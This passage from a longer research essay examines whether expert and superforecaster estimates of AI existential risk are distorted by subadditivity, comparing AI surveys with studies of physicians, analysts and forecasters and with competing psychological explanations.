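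Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, and so had more opportunity to compare them with other rare events, gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not experimental evidence. An employee of the institute also expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, and a reader replied that even a thousandfold reduction would count as smaller.

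The question format is also unlikely to explain the disagreement between concerned and sceptical forecasters. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both groups knew the other side's arguments and worked together to find short-term questions that would change their minds. Physicians' probabilities in the medical studies added up to less than 200%, whereas these two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 160, so subadditivity could explain very little of the difference.

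### What the tournament's first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, all on short-term matters such as renewable energy, bioweapons and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, though both groups expected it to be slower than it was. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and superforecasters had given 9.7%.

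This matters for the 0.38% because the superforecasters' estimate of extinction depended on when they expected advanced AI. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered Hadshar's comparison gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% if AGI had arrived by 2070. That 1% equals the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes. For anyone who now expects AGI well before 2070, the higher figure for AI is the better starting point, and the total should be higher too.

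The results are weaker evidence on whether AGI would kill everyone if it arrived. A forecaster who underestimates the pace of AI progress can still be right about the obstacles to extinction. The 38 questions measure accuracy, and the groups could have been equally accurate whether or not their probabilities added up.

### Dividing the risk among scenarios

Surveys before 2020 mostly asked how large the risk from AI was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012 to 2014 in which people working in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 20%, while technical researchers put it at about 7%. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked which kinds of catastrophe specialists found most likely. In August 2020 they asked 135 prominent researchers in AI safety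 and governance to divide the risk among several scenarios, and 75 replied.

Shares like these cannot show whether respondents would assign too much total probability to the scenarios if they judged each one separately, because the question is about how the risk divides up, not its size. The shares can still depend on the list of scenarios, as prices did in the prediction markets. If respondents were also drawn towards equal shares, a scenario's share would depend partly on how many others the authors named, and splitting one scenario in two would tend to increase its combined share.

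The scenarios in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also overlapped. Its authors acknowledge problems with mutual exclusivity and advise readers to treat the results only as signposts. In a discussion of the survey, one reader complained that a question seemed to combine the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. An author agreed and explained that in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by deciding differently about AI. A respondent who pictured only one of these cases would have judged a narrower event than the authors intended.

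### Newer surveys and the missing experiment

Newer studies have added little about separate causes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes a lack of data on which scenarios AI experts find most plausible. It also reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The enhancement effect would predict this, because someone who knows more ways for AI to go wrong has more support for the possibility of catastrophe. But people who are already worried are also more likely to study the subject. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had given the matter little or no thought had the same median estimate as the whole sample, 5%, so familiarity does not seem to affect the median much.

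*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a paper from March 2026, reports much higher numbers from an audience at Harvard University. Its survey adapted the general AI Impacts question, adding the condition that AI development continues unimpeded. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% range. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so the result is weak evidence about researchers in general. The added condition, the different answer format, and developments in AI since 2023 may also explain some of the difference.

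The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025, is a more systematic effort. It began with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer questions roughly every month. One early question described scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would say that each one most closely matched reality. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ greatly, since an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would see no chance of a majority choosing it. Predicted shares of a vote must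 also add up to 100%, so a total of 100% would not show that the experts' probabilities for the scenarios were coherent.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that its results were coming soon. Of all these surveys, hers come closest to a direct unpacking experiment on AI researchers, because she assigned the wordings at random. But they compare the whole with only one of its parts. In a complete experiment, researchers would ask one random group about extinction or disempowerment from AI, and four others about one cause each: loss of control, deliberate misuse, war between states, or any other AI-related cause. They could then add these four groups' means, provided that the descriptions did not overlap.

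A survey as large as the one in 2023 would be big enough to test for subadditivity. With about 550 researchers in each group and answers as widely spread as they were then, chance would typically shift the difference between the whole and the sum of its parts by a little over two percentage points. If the four causes added up to 25% and the whole came to 16%, the nine-point gap would be strong evidence of subadditivity.

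## What the groups have in common and where they differ

No one has yet run such an experiment on AI researchers, so most of the evidence on how experts' probabilities add up comes from other professions. The table compares results from those professions with the two large collections of AI estimates. The feedback column shows whether people in each field usually learn how such cases turn out.

| Who judged | What they judged | Parts | Did one person judge every part? | Feedback | Total |
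|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto medical students | Whether a heart patient survives his hospital stay | 2 | No | Little so far | 99% |
| Tel Aviv physicians | How long the same patient lives | 4 | No | Sometimes | 164% |
| Residents and trained physicians | Causes of chest pain | Several | Yes | Often | 137% |
| Dutch general practitioners | Diagnoses, short list | 3 | Yes | Often | 121–122% |
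| Dutch general practitioners | Diagnoses, long list | 6 | Yes | Often | 168–198% |
| Scholars of history and international relations | Peace or war in 1962 | 2 | Yes | Never | About 100% |
| Scholars of history and international relations | Peace or war in 1962 | 2 | No | Never | Clearly above 100% |
| Political experts | Futures of Canada | Many | Yes | After years | 158% (foxes 209%) |
| British intelligence analysts | Whether a detainee is friendly or hostile | 2 | Yes | Seldom | 95–98% |
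| British intelligence analysts | Which tribe he belongs to | 4 | Yes | Seldom | 154–177% |
| Canadian intelligence trainees | Which of two groups a stranger belongs to | 2 | Yes | Seldom | 91% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, against the same from AI in general | 1, against the whole | No | None | Part 19.4%, whole 16.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Causes of human extinction by 2100 | 4, against the whole | Yes | None | Parts 0.47%, whole 1% |

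The options traders and attorneys judged several different sets of outcomes, so no single total represents their judgments. But Fox and colleagues attributed the traders' prices to subadditive probabilities, and Fox and Birke found that the attorneys' judgments were consistent with support theory.

### Two outcomes and longer lists

When one person judges two complementary outcomes close together, the answers usually add up to about 100%. The Canadian trainees are the exception at 91%, and part of that gap came from confusing two kinds of probability. Totals vary more when the questions are separated. The Toronto students' answers added up to 99% even though each student saw only one question, but the totals were clearly above 100% for the scholars of the missile crisis and for the Canadian graduates who judged graffiti suspects on separate pages.

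The number of parts has a larger effect, which is clearest in comparisons where little else changed. Totals for the British analysts who worked freely rose from 98% for two categories to 154% for four tribes, on the same page and about the same detainee. The Dutch doctors' average total rose from 121% to 183% when the list grew from three entries to six. The relationship is weaker between studies. The Canadian exercise had far more branches than the detainee case had tribes, yet its average total was no higher, perhaps because hedgehogs dismissed many of the branches.

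The evidence that separate questioning raises the total is weaker. Four groups of Tel Aviv physicians, each judging one outcome, reached 164%, while the British analysts, each judging all four tribes in a row, reached 154% and 177%. Among the Stanford students, the total for the statistics course was higher when one person judged all four majors (218%) than when different people did (187%). The missile crisis experiment, the only one in the table that compared the two arrangements among experts, found a clear difference. Seeing all the questions together may help most when there are only two, because the second answer is 100% minus the first. With four, people have to add up their answers, which most evidently don't do.

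### What expertise changes

None of these studies gave experts and laypeople the same list and compared their totals. The Tel Aviv physicians and the Toronto students read about the same farmer but answered different questions. The Stanford students' totals for four majors ran from 142% to 218%, which overlaps with the doctors' and analysts' totals. But guessing a student's major is so unlike diagnosing a patient that the overlap shows only that expert totals can be as large as lay ones.

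Tetlock's scenario exercises come closest to a proper comparison of experts with non-experts. The exercises had a larger effect on specialists than on dilettantes, which suggests that expertise does not reduce subadditivity, but the dilettantes were professionals too.

"Expertise" also covers both knowledge of a subject and skill with probability. Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies. In two of them, the pull towards equal shares weakened as people knew more about the subject. In another, leading experts in decision analysis still showed it, even though their field includes methods for obtaining probabilities from other people.

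Subject knowledge can also increase subadditivity, through the enhancement effect. This is consistent with the finding that knowledge reduces it, because the result depends on the kind of knowledge. If a doctor knows that a test result rules out three of five diagnoses, only two remain whose probability the doctor could overestimate. Knowing a typical patient with each of the five instead gives the doctor some support for every diagnosis, which may raise the judged probability of each.

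Experience does not reliably make long-range forecasts more accurate either. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period grew longer on topics where specialists had no advantage over short periods.

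### Random error and equal shares

Support theory attributes the excess to the evidence that a description brings to mind. It predicts that experts will be sensitive to wording, and that those who know something in favour of every possibility will have the highest totals. Two other explanations make different predictions.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes. In their model, a person estimates how likely an event is by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with probability d. Suppose a doctor remembers 100 patients, 25 of whom had a certain outcome, and d is 10%. On average she recognises 22.5 of the 25 and wrongly counts 7.5 of the other 75, so she counts 30 patients and answers 30%. If there are four possible outcomes with 25 patients each, she gives each one 30%, and her estimates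 add up to 120%.

Each of her answers has moved a fifth of the way from 25% to 50%. The general formula is

average estimate = P + d − 2dP

where P is the probability she would give without mistakes. Estimates below 50% rise because there are more cases to count wrongly than to miss, and estimates above 50% fall for the opposite reason. For a complete list of n outcomes the average total is 1 + (n − 2)d, which is exactly 100% when n is 2. For the parts of a larger event, the sum exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d.

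The random mistakes produce a systematic distortion, so averaging many people's answers does not remove it. Costello and Watts tested the model by adding people's probabilities for two events and subtracting their probabilities for "both" and for "at least one". The errors should cancel, leaving zero, and in two experiments the average result was very close to zero. *Contrasting stochastic and support theory accounts of subadditivity* (Bearden, Fox and Wallsten, 2008) compares an explanation based on random variation with support theory.

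If random error is the cause, experts who recall their cases more reliably should have smaller excesses, and the wording of a question should make no difference as long as the event is the same.

Fox and Clemen's explanation is that people start by dividing probability equally among the possibilities they have in mind, whose number can depend on how the question is worded, and then adjust too little. A person asked whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week tends to think of two cases and start near 50%. A person asked whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday tends to think of seven and start near 14%. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of the study behind this finding, was mostly successful, but it found weaker effects and no consistent support in some scenarios.

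An expert who divides 100% across a list of outcomes moves towards equal shares, and the total stays at 100%. If the expert instead treats each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question, each estimate starts from 50%. The arithmetic is then the same as for random error: four outcomes at 25%, each pulled a fifth of the way to 50%, become 30% each and add up to 120%.

Rescaling the judgments to total 100% does not undo either distortion. Suppose the right probabilities for four outcomes are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Moving each a fifth of the way towards 50% gives 18%, 26%, 34% and 42%, which total 120%. Dividing by 1.2 gives 15%, 22%, 28% and 35%. These add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but each is still a third of the way from the right probability to an equal share of 25%.

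### How the explanations fit the cases

The random-error formula fits the Dutch doctors' averages well. Their totals of about 121% for three entries imply that d is about 21%. With the same d, six entries should add up to 1 + 4 × 0.21, or 184%, and the doctors' average was 183%. The formula fits the individual cases less well, with six-entry totals of 168%, 182% and 198%. A pull towards 50% on each separate scale the doctors marked would fit equally well, so their answers don't show which explanation is right.

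The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates do not fit Costello and Watts's model, in which no average estimate can fall below the error rate d. Redelmeier and colleagues found an average estimate of 14% for the patient's death in hospital, so d could be at most 14%, and the estimates for the four outcomes should have added up to no more than 128%. They added up to 164%, and even the lower end of the confidence interval was 134%. A version of the model with different error rates for different events might do better, and Costello and Watts accept that their assumption of equal rates is somewhat unrealistic.

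Random error also cannot explain why attorneys gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail, because the description does not change the number of cases to count. It cannot explain why AI researchers rated loss of control above AI in general either, because misreading cases can make an individual rate a part above its whole but does not change the order of the group averages. Starting from 50% does not explain the researchers' ratings, since both were answers to single questions. Of the three explanations, only support theory allows for this result.

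The same limit applies to the doctors who rated a sequence of two steps as more likely than one of them. Costello and Watts calculate that random error should make a person rate a combination above a given component at most half the time, and above at least one of two components at most two thirds of the time. The rates in the survey by Arkes and colleagues were 70% to 87%. The comparison is rough because the survey also counted as errors the answers of some doctors who gave the same round number to the whole sequence and to a step.

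The pull towards equal shares best fits the answers of the Stanford doctors, which had to total 100%. The conditions covered by "none of the above" took up one of the three entries on the short list and four of the six on the long list, so their equal share doubled from 33% to 67%. The doctors' total for these conditions rose from 50% to 69%. A weight of 57% on equal shares reproduces both totals if the doctors' own opinion was 72%. But the same weight predicts 22% for gastroenteritis on the long list, where the doctors gave 16%.

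None of the three explanations accounts for separate groups of scholars giving peace and war probabilities that total more than 100%. Explaining that result requires something like the revision by Idson and colleagues. The three explanations also don't account for the superforecasters' results, since all three imply that the parts will add up to at least as much as the whole. Most likely, several mechanisms operate at once and the format of the question determines which one dominates.

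### Whether the whole or the parts are wrong

If the possibilities are mutually exclusive and cover every case, their probabilities must add up to 100%, so experts whose estimates total more have overestimated at least some of the parts. In the studies that had a standard of accuracy, the Tel Aviv physicians, the British analysts and the experts on Canada all overestimated the parts.

Overestimating the probability of one outcome means underestimating the combined probability of the others. The lawyers who fell short of their trial goals may have overestimated their chances because they underestimated how likely they were to fall short in one way or another. If so, listing those ways would have improved their forecasts.

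For an event that may never happen, the sum of the parts and the direct estimate can both be wrong. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur, which can be checked against records. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated some specific causes regardless of how common they were. This suggests that estimates for a narrow cause are likely to be too high, while estimates for a broad category containing many narrow causes are likely to be less inflated or too low.

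Under the random-error formula, estimating a rare event's probability cause by cause can produce a much larger error than estimating it directly. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 1%, split equally among ten causes, and d is also 1%. Direct estimates of the disaster average about 2%, twice the true probability. Estimates for the ten causes average about 1.1% each, for a total of about 11%, eleven times the true probability.

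Listing possibilities can improve an estimate when it reminds people of something they had overlooked. This seems to be uncommon among experts, whose totals are better explained by neglect of possibilities they know about than by forgetting. When an expert's estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole, the evidence therefore favours lowering the parts before raising the whole. That evidence is modest, because the studies with known correct answers covered outcomes that were fairly likely or fully listed, and none covered a rare event with an unknown set of causes.

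### How the conditions of AI estimates compare

The table gives little sign that feedback teaches people to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Doctors often learn what was wrong with a patient, but their totals were about as high as those of analysts, who seldom learn the outcome. This may be because learning the correct diagnosis doesn't show a doctor that her probabilities for five diagnoses added up to 137%. She can check that when she makes the estimates, without knowing the outcome. People who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe have never learned the outcome, but this may not make their totals any higher.

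Missing feedback matters more for accuracy. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, the specialists' advantage depended on whether a few events happened. It would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Because one rare event can change how the forecasters rank, 25 years of results are a weak test of who judges rare events well.

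The possible distortion also depends on how rare the event is. Most of the professionals judged outcomes that they thought had a 10% to 70% chance, and the sum of the parts was rarely double the whole. For an event with a true probability near 1%, a small upward pull on each cause could multiply the total, as in the example of the ten causes. The distortion also depends heavily on the forecaster. The median superforecaster put extinction from pathogens at 0.012%. Someone prone to even small random errors could not average an estimate that low, so by the formula, such errors would add almost nothing to this forecaster's total. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% leaves room for much more error. If d were 2%, the estimates for four causes judged separately would add up to six percentage points more than the estimate for the whole.

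AI scenarios, like Tetlock's scenarios for Canada, tend to be vivid, with a named mechanism and a sequence of events. The AI researchers seem to have responded to such a mechanism, while much of the detail the tournament teams discussed was about obstacles, which would tend to lower an estimate.

The forecasters in the tournament had another advantage over most of the professionals in the table. Many had long practice with numerical forecasts, and they could check each part against its whole. However, answering every question may also bias their forecasts. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) studies experts who give probabilities online or in a workbook instead of in an interview. In its model, a reported probability combines the expert's real opinion with bias from the way the possibilities are divided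 and from anchoring on earlier answers. A forecaster who starts with a very low figure for one cause may carry it over to the next, and the resulting set can be coherent but too low throughout.

The AI researchers each saw only one version of the extinction question, so their situation was closer to that of the Tel Aviv physicians. The superforecasters' result also doesn't show how they would handle a longer list. Giving separate probabilities for twenty ways that AI might cause a catastrophe would be much more like the Canadian exercise than the tournament.
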